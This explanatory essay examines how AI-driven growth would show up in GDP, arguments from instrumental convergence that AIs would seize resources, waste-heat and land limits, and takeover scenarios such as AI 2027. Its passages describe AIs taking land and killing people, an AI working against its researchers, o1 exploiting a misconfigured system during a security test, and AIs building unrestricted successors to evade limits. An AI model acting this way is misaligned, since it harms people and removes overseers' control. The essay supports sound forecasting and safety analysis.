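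How much machine-made goods add to GDP growth depends on their share of spending. Trammell (2025) explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by spending on each. If machine-made goods account for 2% of spending and their quantity doubles in a year while the output of everything else stays flat, GDP grows by about 2%. If their price halves every time their quantity doubles, their share stays at 2%. After ten years of this, the economy would be making about a thousand times as many of them, but measured GDP would have risen by only about a fifth.

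The same doubling can also produce enormous GDP growth.

| Share of spending on goods that double | Growth of everything else | GDP growth in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | About 2% |
| 20% | None | About 20% |
| 50% | None | About 50% |

A build-out could plausibly start near the bottom of this table. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery after AGI arrives, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Machines and factories would then take up a growing share of spending while their output grew rapidly, and GDP would rise too. Later, when machines made everything cheaply, that share would stay high if owners mostly wanted more machines, but it could shrink to almost nothing if they had enough and spent their money on old master paintings or human company.

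In Trammell's own example, a new invention lowers GDP growth. At first people want only one good, and its output grows by 2% a year. Automation then speeds up production and makes a second good possible. For a while people put all the extra capacity into the new good, and GDP grows by 30% a year. Then output of the old good starts doubling annually while the new one stops improving. By that time the old good accounts for only one sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows by 1.5% a year. The invention makes everyone better off, but without it GDP would have grown by 100% a year.

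A reader, Jess Riedel, replied that this is close to Baumol's cost disease, in which slow-improving services come to dominate spending. He thinks the result comes mainly from the assumed preferences, and that growth would be slow after AI surpassed people only if whoever controlled the economy had odd wants. If even some of them wanted to build giant computers or explore the Andromeda galaxy, he would expect rapid GDP growth. The disagreement shows how much a GDP forecast depends on the tastes it assumes, even when forecasters agree about industrial capacity.

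Valuing output at old prices does not solve the problem. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make nearly 10²¹ a year. At the 1949 price, a year's production would be worth billions of times as much as everything else the world produces. Binder avoids converting his results to GDP for this reason. He also argues that physical output is a better guide than GDP to military power and material abundance.

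Measures of growth in today's AI industry already diverge widely. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, more than 140% a year. They estimate that computing capacity grew by over 200% a year, and that AI output, adjusted for better models and falling prices, grew by more than 2,000% a year. The last figure depends heavily on treating better benchmark scores as more output, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how closely such scores track economic value.

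Most of this growth is hard to see in GDP because firms buy AI services as inputs, and because prices fall almost as fast as output rises. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that semiconductors remained a modest part of GDP for decades for the same reason. The IMF (2026) argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays, but understates its wider effects by missing productivity gains elsewhere.

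Korinek and McKelvey propose an "AI GDP" that treats AI as a separate economy trading with the human one. Electricity and maintenance count as imports, and training a model counts as investment. They present it as a supplement, since ordinary GDP is still useful for tracking human welfare. Counts of robots, power stations and tonnes of steel would be more direct than either measure for forecasting construction.

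### Whose wants the output would serve

If people own the machines, a large market for consumer goods is a reasonable forecast for at least the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand beyond that is harder to predict. Alexander imagines the very rich ordering glacier water from Pluto because they can't think of anything better to buy. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that even when machines can do the work, people will still want other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, as some still pay for horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them.

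AIs might instead own the machines and have tastes they learned from people. Developers train AI on human writing, so an AI could come to value gardens, stories or fine buildings without any person asking for them. Someone could also build in a preference deliberately. In Alexander's example, a philanthropist sets up an automated charity that funds mathematical research forever. The charity's influence on the economy depends on how much money it holds. The removal test could then give the wrong answer, because an AI might build a concert hall that no human would ever enter.

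A forecaster who expects AIs to build concert halls on a planet without people should explain which human tastes would survive and why they would require the physical object. An AI that learned to love gardens from descriptions might be satisfied with simulated ones, and would then buy computers and electricity instead of soil. There is little evidence on either point, so such concert halls are possible, but there is no basis for estimating how many would be built.

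AIs with aims unrelated to anything people want would have no use for consumer goods, except perhaps to trade with people who still controlled something valuable, but they could still buy machines for a long time. One of Alexander's readers found it hard to believe that a brilliant AI would have no better idea than endless production, and it might well have one. By the turnpike argument, though, a patient AI would still build up its industry first.

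The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of this outcome in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels but with no conscious beings, or none whose welfare mattered, to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. An economy owned by AIs would fit this description only if the AIs had no experiences or interests that counted morally. His warning is about what such a society would be worth, and it gives no reason to expect growth to stop, because, as Korinek notes, a machine does not have to be conscious to absorb resources.

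## Why an AI would take resources, and which ones

An economy without human customers would keep growing only if whoever ran it kept wanting more energy and material. The usual argument that an AI would want them is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. If the thesis holds, a forecaster can predict that an AI would build mines and power stations without knowing its final goals.

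The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case that an AI would take resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm unless its designers took great care. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, including chess, and the robot has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that money would buy the robot chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to rob banks. It would also have a reason to get resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

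Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and a more careful form. Some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. To get from there to a threat to people, the argument needs four premises:

1. The AI has a goal that more resources would serve.
2. The benefit of having more does not run out.
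3. Taking the resources costs the AI less than they yield.
4. People depend on the resources it takes.

If only the last premise were false, the AI would still build on an enormous scale, but people could live alongside it.

### Is expansion a human trait?

Some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the argument projects human ambition onto machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepts that a physical machine can reason but does not think conquest follows from reasoning. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that the goals have to come from somewhere else.

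In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, neuroscientist Anthony Zador and AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people mistakenly associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win status and offspring. Female Asian elephants are also intelligent, but they live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun argue that AI has no survival instinct because it has not been through natural selection, and they expect it to serve whatever goals people set. *The Selfish Machine* notes that, on this view, evolved aliens might threaten us but machines we build would not.

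The objection works against a writer who expects an AI to expand because empires did, but not against Omohundro, who argues from what would be useful to the AI. By "drive" he means a tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes a similar point about chess in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about pawns, but it fights for every one because it searches for moves that win.

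Pinker and Bostrom both start from the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want power for its own sake. Bostrom agrees, but thinks power would help with most of the other goals it might have. The fact that people set the goals doesn't settle whether an AI would seek power, since Omohundro's robot has exactly the goal its makers gave it.

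Bostrom also considers a subtler version of the objection, that people pile up wealth far beyond their needs largely for status, so an AI with nobody to impress might want only enough computing power to run its own mind. He replies that extra energy and matter could become faster computers, backups or defences, and that such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth. This shows that the resources would have uses, but whether a particular AI would care about those uses depends on its goal.

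Developers may also select AIs in some of the ways that evolution selected animals. Yudkowsky says that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. They want AIs that persist with hard problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that revealed the answer. This is good evidence that o1 persisted at an assigned task, but it didn't try to keep anything it had gained access to.

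### Goals that can be finished

Many goals need very few resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Building power stations first would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

Bostrom argues that even a small goal could lead an AI to acquire resources without limit if doing so has no downside for it. Suppose it wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI keeps checking as long as it has no better use for the resources.

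The argument is fragile, because even a very small penalty for using resources would end checking that would otherwise continue indefinitely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has made a mistake, and that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. If the penalty for each check is a billionth of the value of success, the AI stops after six checks, because the benefit of a seventh would be smaller than the penalty.

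Designers might therefore try to build AIs that accept a good enough result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that this would be safe, because such an AI could get a good enough result by building a second, more ambitious AI. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that the easiest option for a lazy AI might be to make servants that are not lazy. This is a serious problem for a limit that covers only the AI's own effort. A limit that also counted what its creations used would be harder to evade, but nobody knows how to specify one reliably.

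Impatience might not stop expansion either. Bostrom considers an AI that cares less about resources the later it gets them. A probe launched in 100 million years would bring it almost nothing by its present standards, but the resources used to launch it would also be worth almost nothing, so the AI would still launch it.

The number of AIs also matters. If 100 AIs start with a gigawatt each, and 99 are content with that while one doubles its supply every year, after ten years that one uses 1,024 gigawatts and the other 99 use 99 gigawatts combined. Total construction therefore depends mostly on the AI that wants the most, unless people or other AIs restrain it.

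### What it costs to take something

Something can be useful to have but not worth trying to get. Gallow points out that a billion dollars might help him, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Likewise, showing that an AI would benefit from a continent's worth of solar panels does not show that it would build them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote a mathematical model to show when an AI would take resources. They divide the universe into regions, and the AI tries to maximise its total score for the final states of all the regions. Resources make more actions available to it, and some actions produce resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels do once they have generated more energy than it took to make them.

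Suppose the AI doesn't care what happens in one region, and that taking resources from it would allow a better result elsewhere than the AI could otherwise get. In the model, every best plan then provably exploits that region. The same holds if the AI cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

Their simplest example is a universe made of bits. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the AI wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If people live in a region of ten bits that the AI doesn't care about, and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of their bits. If it does care about their region, it changes as many of their bits as it can to 1s and burns the others, regardless of the arrangement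 the people preferred.

The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and the conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. These are that the AI maximises a total, predicts the results of its actions perfectly, and has no rivals it can't predict. If the assumptions are roughly true, an AI's indifference to people is enough to put them at risk.

Gallow starts from different assumptions and gets a different answer. He gives each possible future a random value, independent of the others, and asks what an AI with those desires would choose. The AI is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so if it could only seize a power station or leave it alone, it would have even odds of doing each. With more options the odds can become unequal, but each of n options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% when there are three.

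He does find some biases. The AI tends to favour plans with more predictable results, and in many situations it prefers to keep its present desires. It also leans toward choices that leave it more options later. Suppose it can take a prize today and end the game, or wait and choose one of four others on the following days. Today's prize has a one in five chance of being its favourite, so there is an 80% chance that it waits.

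That last bias looks a lot like a wish for resources, since energy and materials also keep options open. But Gallow says the two can favor different choices. For example, an AI might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, gives it the same choice again. The AI would be biased toward the roulette.

The disagreement is about what goals an AI is likely to have. In Gallow's model, the value an AI gives one possible future is unrelated to the value it gives any other, so an AI that likes a future with a thousand paperclips is no more likely than any other AI to like one with a thousand and one. Hardly any AI in Gallow's sample would want as much as possible of anything. In the other model, the AI's values add up across regions, so a gain in one region is worth having whatever happens elsewhere. Real AIs get their goals from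 training, which doesn't choose goals at random or guarantee that values add up across regions. Gallow concludes that researchers should study what future AIs will want, or whether they will want anything.

For forecasts, the argument is strongest when an AI has an open-ended goal, such as making a company more profitable or finding as many drugs as possible. Developers have commercial reasons to build such AIs. The argument is much weaker as a claim about all intelligent machines.

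Even an AI with an open-ended goal has to weigh the drawbacks of taking resources. Some people assume that superintelligence would make those drawbacks small. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the AI doesn't want, so this assumes something about its desires. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt the calculation to build a power station. But it could presumably run a second copy of itself to do the building, so the loss of time and attention probably does shrink as ability grows. Resistance from others may not shrink in the same way. Bostrom notes that an AI may find expansion not worthwhile if it lacks efficient technology for it, or if rivals of similar power have already claimed what is within reach.

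An AI might also find it easier to trade for resources than to take them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect powerful AIs to cooperate with people only while trade is the easiest way to get what people have, in response to critics who argue that such AIs would cooperate for their own benefit. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but it compares trade only with no trade, not with conquest. As an invented example, suppose the people on a piece of land do work worth $100 a year to an AI, which could earn $1,000 a year by covering the land with solar panels. The AI gains more from trading with them than from ignoring them, but it gains most from taking the land if they can't defend it. In MIRI's article, Yudkowsky compares people in this position to horses after the arrival of the car. The horses' labour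 still had some value, but not always enough to cover the cost of their hay.

### What machines would compete with people for

An AI could take a lot without harming anyone if it wanted resources that people don't use. It would need fewer kinds of resources than people do, and only some of the same ones.

| Resource | What machines would use it for | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit land | Solar panels | Farmland, forests, places to live |
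| Electricity and fuel | Running and building equipment | Heating, water pumps, fertiliser |
| Metals | Wires, motors, structures | Mainly cheap goods, unless machines scrapped existing grids and buildings |
| Cool air and water | Carrying away heat | River water and, eventually, a mild climate |
| Food | Nothing | – |
| Oxygen to breathe | Nothing | – |

Human bodies would be a poor source of material, despite Yudkowsky's well-known remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. A body contains about four grams of iron, so eight billion people contain about 32,000 tonnes. The world's steelworks make that much steel in about nine minutes.

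Plants and animals would be worth more, but they could be burned only once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 megajoules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it hold about 100 megajoules of chemical energy. Burning them would therefore release as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Burning all life on the world's land would supply about 24 years of human energy use at today's rate. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would use that up in just over four years. The land would still receive sunlight afterwards, so it is worth far more to a machine than what grows there.

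Machines would also have little reason to use up the oxygen. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would consume less than 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An AI that was indifferent to people could cover farmland with solar panels, but it would have to be hostile to strip the air of oxygen to suffocate them.

### Why not leave Earth?

Machines don't need air or food, so they might do better in space, where sunlight is constant and asteroids contain metals that nobody is using. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky reports that the same argument is common among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

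The argument does expose an anthropocentric assumption. People prize Earth because they can't live anywhere else without elaborate equipment. A forecaster who expects machines to fight over it for the same reason is assuming that they share human biological needs, such as breathable air.

Cooling alone would not keep machines on Earth, though it is sometimes given as a reason for them to stay and sometimes as a reason to leave. Air and water carry heat away easily on Earth, while in a vacuum heat can leave only as radiation. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre in space would need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. At about Earth's distance from the Sun, solar panels that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would need to cover about 2.9 square kilometres to power it. The radiators would add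 to the cost, but they would be smaller than the panels.

A stronger reason to expect them to stay, at least at first, is that industry is already here. Earth has the mines, power stations, ports and chip factories that would make the first space equipment. Lifting a kilogram free of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, and rockets use many times that. Builders could avoid most of the lifting by making things in space, but they would have to start small. NASA's proposed lunar factory, for example, would have begun with a seed of 100 tonnes. If that seed doubled every year, it would take 23 years to reach a billion tonnes, which is about half the steel that industry on Earth already makes in a year.

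An AI could go to space and still take Earth's resources. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, the greater supply of energy elsewhere isn't enough to rule this out. An AI that wants more will take both, unless taking Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. People have long gotten more out of Earth's land and minerals than they put in, so a more capable AI probably could too.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no desire to leave Earth its sunlight may take it, even if sparing it would mean giving up very little energy. He supposes that the AI surrounds the Sun with collectors, a project that belongs to a much later stage of expansion. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for it. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Arnault would give up the same share of his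 fortune by handing a stranger $77, but he doesn't do that for everyone who might like $77.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on abundance alone, but it leaves open what would happen if the AI cared slightly. In the model with regions, the AI spares a region when it would lose more there than it could gain elsewhere. With the whole Sun available, Earth's sunlight adds less than a billionth to the AI's energy supply. An AI that valued a living Earth at a billionth of everything else it could have would therefore leave the gap for that sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can make an AI care even that much, and adds that if they could, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for humans to survive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive.

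He is right that caring matters more than abundance, but an AI with abundant resources would need to care much less about people to spare them. His figure of 800 gigawatts also leaves out most of the sunlight needed to grow their food. Crops turn very little of the light that falls on them into food, and the world's cropland receives a few thousand times as much power as human bodies use. If machines wanted all the land on the planet, sparing that cropland would be a noticeable sacrifice.

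Earth would therefore be in the most danger early on, when it held nearly all of the AI's industry and sparing it would mean giving up much of the possible growth. A slightly benevolent AI might leave Earth alone once it had the rest of the solar system, but it might have already covered the farmland to get there. The outcome would also depend on exactly what the AI valued. As in the universe of bits, an AI that cared about Earth might remake it to its own taste. A curious AI might be satisfied with a few sealed gardens and a good record of the rest of life on Earth, though some people hope curiosity would lead a superintelligence to keep that life going.

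### Waste heat

Machines that stayed on Earth would eventually warm it, even without releasing greenhouse gases, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. This heat hardly matters at present, because people use about 20 terawatts (TW) while Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight.

A planet settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Absorbing 1% more energy therefore raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (K), so the warming is

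255 × 0.01 / 4 ≈ 0.6 K

which is the same as 0.6 °C. One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1,200 TW, or sixty times present energy use, and six doublings would reach it.

| Doublings of energy use | Power | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1.1% | 0.7 K |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 4.3% | 2.7 K |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 17% | 10 K |
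| 12 | 81,920 TW | 68% | 35 K |

Actual warming would be greater, because a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and because melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' best estimate is that this warms the planet by about 3 K, including these feedbacks. Spread over the whole Earth, 1,200 TW is about 2.4 watts per square metre. In the same proportion, it would cause almost 2 K of warming, on top of any already caused by greenhouse gases.

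If energy use kept pace with an economy that doubled every year, each step in this table would take one year. The oceans heat up slowly, so they would delay the warming. That would give people more time to adapt, but energy use could double several times before anyone felt the full effect of the heat already being released. A government that wanted to stop at 2 K would therefore have to act on forecasts rather than wait for measured temperatures to reach that level.

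This calculation applies only to energy added beyond the sunlight Earth already absorbs. Nuclear fission, fusion, fossil fuels and power beamed down from satellites all add heat. Wind turbines don't, because the Sun drives the wind, and the wind's energy would have turned into heat anyway.

### Land under solar panels

Solar panels on the ground also use sunlight that was already arriving, but they can still warm the planet if they are darker than the ground they cover. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the sunlight and turns 20% into electricity, which later becomes heat. If the bare ground reflected a share r of the sunlight, each watt of electricity adds (r − 0.10)/0.20 watts of heat.

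| Surface that the panels cover | Sunlight it reflected | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | About 12% | 0.1 watts |
| Grassland or crops | About 20% | 0.5 watts |
| Bright desert | About 35% | 1.25 watts |
| Fresh snow | About 80% | 3.5 watts |

These figures ignore clouds, which would reduce the differences somewhat. A nuclear power station today releases about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, including the electricity itself. Solar panels in a desert add less than half as much heat per watt of electricity, while panels on snow add slightly more. In AI 2027, machines cover the icecaps with panels, which would be a particularly bad place to put them for anyone who cared about the climate.

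Solar power would run out of land before its heat became extreme. Panels at a sunny site would average about 40 watts per square metre, the same as Binder's film. The Sahara, with about 9 million square kilometres, could supply 360 TW, which is just over four doublings from today's 20 TW. Reaching 1,200 TW would take 30 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Africa and almost twice that of the world's cropland. Covering all of Earth's land would yield only about 6,000 TW, or just over eight doublings, even if all of it were as sunny as a desert. Adding floating panels on every ocean would allow almost ten.

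An AI that wanted to spare people could put its first solar panels in deserts, where few people live and little grows. But if the economy doubled every year, the panels would cover the Sahara in four years and need the same area again in the fifth. Anyone who expects solar growth to spare farmland therefore has to explain who would stop it once the deserts were full, or expect the next power stations to be in space.

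### Who needs a habitable Earth?

A shortage of copper limits any builder, but two degrees of warming limits only builders that need or value a planet where people can live. Those would include people, if they were in charge, and any AI that still relied on human workers or cared about people or wildlife for their own sake.

Even they could exceed 1,200 TW. Reflecting 1% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, with mirrors in orbit or bright particles high in the air, would roughly cancel the average warming, though regional weather would still change. They could also move the hottest industries into space. Both would take effort, and a society racing a rival might delay them.

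An AI with no use for people would have only weak reasons of its own to keep Earth cool. If its chips ran at 75 °C in air at 15 °C, ten degrees of warming would mean they needed about 20% more airflow. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information also rises with temperature, but only by about 3.5% for ten degrees. A thousandfold increase in energy supply would far outweigh the extra energy needed for cooling.

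## What takeover scenarios show AIs building

Several recent takeover scenarios describe an AI that keeps expanding on Earth whether or not people can still live there. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them, and people lose control and die. In the "slowdown" ending, the company rebuilds its AI so that researchers can read its reasoning, and a small committee of people stays in charge.

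### The race ending

Large-scale construction begins in 2028. The US and China are in an arms race, and both set up special economic zones where an AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who lost their jobs elsewhere work in the zones for very high pay, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

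More zones open around the world in 2029, and by early 2030 the machines have filled them all, along with large parts of the ocean. The AI then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps, finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment", and kills them.

| What the AIs build | When | Would it have a use without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Factories for robots and machinery | From 2028 | Yes, apart from what the workers need |
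| Factories for consumer goods | From 2028 | No |
| Drones, missiles and interceptors | 2028–2029 | Only while there is someone to fight |
| Solar panels on prairies and icecaps | 2030 | Yes |
| Data centres, laboratories, particle colliders | By 2035 | Yes, if the AI wants to do research |
| Office-like rooms for human-like creatures | By 2035 | Only to satisfy the AI's own drives |

The early factories would need canteens, lighting and car parks, because people would build and staff them. The US motor industry employs about a million people to make about a million vehicles a month. If a robot took as much labour as a car, the zones would have roughly a million workers at the end of 2028.

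The laboratories and colliders come from the AI's training. OpenBrain trained its AIs to do research, and in the story they come to want research for its own sake. An AI trained to run a chain of shops might cover the planet with something different. The human-like creatures, who spend all day looking at readouts and approving of everything, also come from training, which rewarded the AI for impressing its evaluators. But simulated creatures could approve just as well, and they wouldn't need rooms, air or food.

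Icecaps are an odd site for solar panels even if the AI doesn't mind warming the planet. They get much less sunlight over a year than deserts do, and none for months in winter.

### How much could machines cover by 2030?

If the zones made a million robots a month, they would be producing them at about 18 times the 2025 rate. Denain and Rivière counted about 670,000 robotic arms, humanoids and four-legged robots produced in that whole year. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* bases the monthly figure on car manufacturing. The US builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, and in the scenario production then grows tenfold within months.

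The figure of a million robots a month assumes one robot for each car the plants used to make. That is cautious by weight, because a car weighs about two tons and a humanoid well under a tenth of that. Precision gears are a tighter limit. At six planetary reducers per humanoid, even 100,000 humanoids a month would need 7.2 million reducers a year, more than twice what the world makes now. But in their notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that many of the "robots" don't move and are new kinds of machine tool or laboratory equipment. That makes a million a month more believable, and it means fewer of the machines are humanoid than the word "robot" suggests.

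Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting a car plant today would take six to ten months. A fivefold speedup would cut that to five to nine weeks. Their forecasts assume ordinary human managers, so they don't contradict Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess, but nothing in the historical record supports it.

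Once the zones in *AI 2027* are running, they would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and they grow faster than that because they can trade with everyone else. Over a few years, growth becomes about 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than today's doubling every twenty years, or a doubling every seven or eight months. One argument for such speeds is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons itself, judging by the weight and floor area of the Empire State Building.

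That comparison leaves out most of the work of making a car. Much of a car's weight arrives at the plant as sheet steel, aluminium or finished parts, and the calculation ignores the mines, mills and suppliers that produced them. Binder's tables include those suppliers and also give a doubling time of about a year, so they support the figure better than the car factory does.

Even if robot production doubled every seven or eight months, the machines would not run out of room by mid-2030. Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, the factories would make about 46 million by then. If each robot needed 1,000 square metres of factory, mine and power station, a generous allowance, the total would be 46,000 square kilometres, which is about the area of Estonia and compares with an ocean nearly 8,000 times larger.

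The solar panels have the same problem. Factories now make very roughly 3,000 square kilometres of panels a year. *AI 2027* doesn't say how much land its machines cover, but covering a million square kilometres of prairie with panels would take more than five years if production doubled every seven or eight months. Converting other factories first, to start at ten times today's production, would cut that to just over three years. Starting from today's level, production would have to double about every ten weeks to cover the area in the two years between the opening of the zones and the killing.

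At the story's stated growth rate, the machines would cover half the world's land in about 2037, seven years later than in the story. Either the date should be later or growth in 2029 would have to be much faster than stated. Seven years is a large error for a scenario dated to the month, but it makes little difference to whether the ending is worth worrying about.

The fastest growth that *AI 2027* considers appears only in a side box, which describes an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the ocean in two months. Predator species turn the algae into more useful materials, and floating factories make these into rockets and more factories. Nothing in this system before the rockets is based on human bodies or workplaces. The main story uses factories and solar panels instead, presumably because readers can picture them and engineers know how to build them.

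### Scenarios in which people stay in charge

The slowdown ending begins with the same kind of zones. Cameras monitor every factory worker while an AI explains how to install each piece of equipment, and new recruits work in shifts to keep the plants running around the clock. By 2029 there are fusion power stations, cures for many diseases and a flying car, and people later start to settle other planets. Human features are useful in the products because people use or buy nearly all of them, and in the early factories because people still work there in mid-2028, when there are too few robots to take everybody's job.

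In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, governments limit construction. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the announcement, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and would grow more without the governments' negotiated "severe limits" on AI progress and robot production. Growing 200-fold in ten years means doubling about every 16 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the same economy as roughly doubling every year, which would multiply it by about a thousand over the decade.

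The limit on robots serves people for a stated reason, so it is not an anthropocentric assumption. It is less clear what the output would consist of. In the footnote, the average person also becomes about 200 times richer, because the population hardly grows and everyone receives a dividend. Binder thinks a roughly tenfold increase would let everyone live like a wealthy American, so most of the output would have to be something other than more houses and cars, such as better medicine, services or goods that nobody has invented yet.

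### Stories with less construction, or none

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI called Sable relies on people and their power stations, laboratories and factories until it can make something better. The replacements are closer to biology than to heavy industry. The book describes trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", a line quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an intelligence with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could build its own self-replicating factories. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence could master DNA well enough to design new organisms in under a week.

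Machines like these have no human features to remove. They would also avoid most of industry's usual delays, because they would grow from air, water and sunlight wherever the AI put them. *Understanding AI* argues that the book's own early chapters show why designing them is probably harder than it sounds. According to those chapters, AI models are so complex that their makers can't design them to behave predictably. A living cell is also extremely complex, so a designer of new organisms would presumably have a similar problem. A superintelligence would be a better designer than any person, but it might still have to grow its organisms, see what went wrong and try again, and a week leaves little time for that.

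Joshua Clymer's *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years* (2025) ends with an AI that controls the world's industry and keeps the surviving people in climate-controlled domes. The domes have a use because people live in them. Those people no longer do anything the AI needs, so it must keep them because it cares about them a little.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. As AI replaces people in each role, those institutions have less reason to respond to them, even if no AI plans a takeover. In this scenario, ordinary companies and governments do the building, one data centre or automated plant at a time, without robot zones or secret laboratories. Features designed for people would disappear from new construction as fast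 as people stopped working in it or paying for it, so a city might still look familiar long after its residents had lost any say over what happened there.

### What the authors predict

Kokotajlo and his colleagues call *AI 2027* their "best guess" and say they aim for accuracy. They based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending on what they thought would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point. They say their forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than afterwards, and compare predicting a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. They chose precise details because a vague account would have hidden the gaps. The icecaps and the office-like rooms are therefore best read as illustrations within a forecast.

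Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as one way things could go, but they do predict its outcome, human extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which they co-wrote, calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Clymer says his story is neither a prediction nor pure fantasy, and that he doesn't expect AI progress to be so fast.

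| Scenario | What the authors offer | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Best guess, with illustrative detail | The AI kills them because they are in the way |
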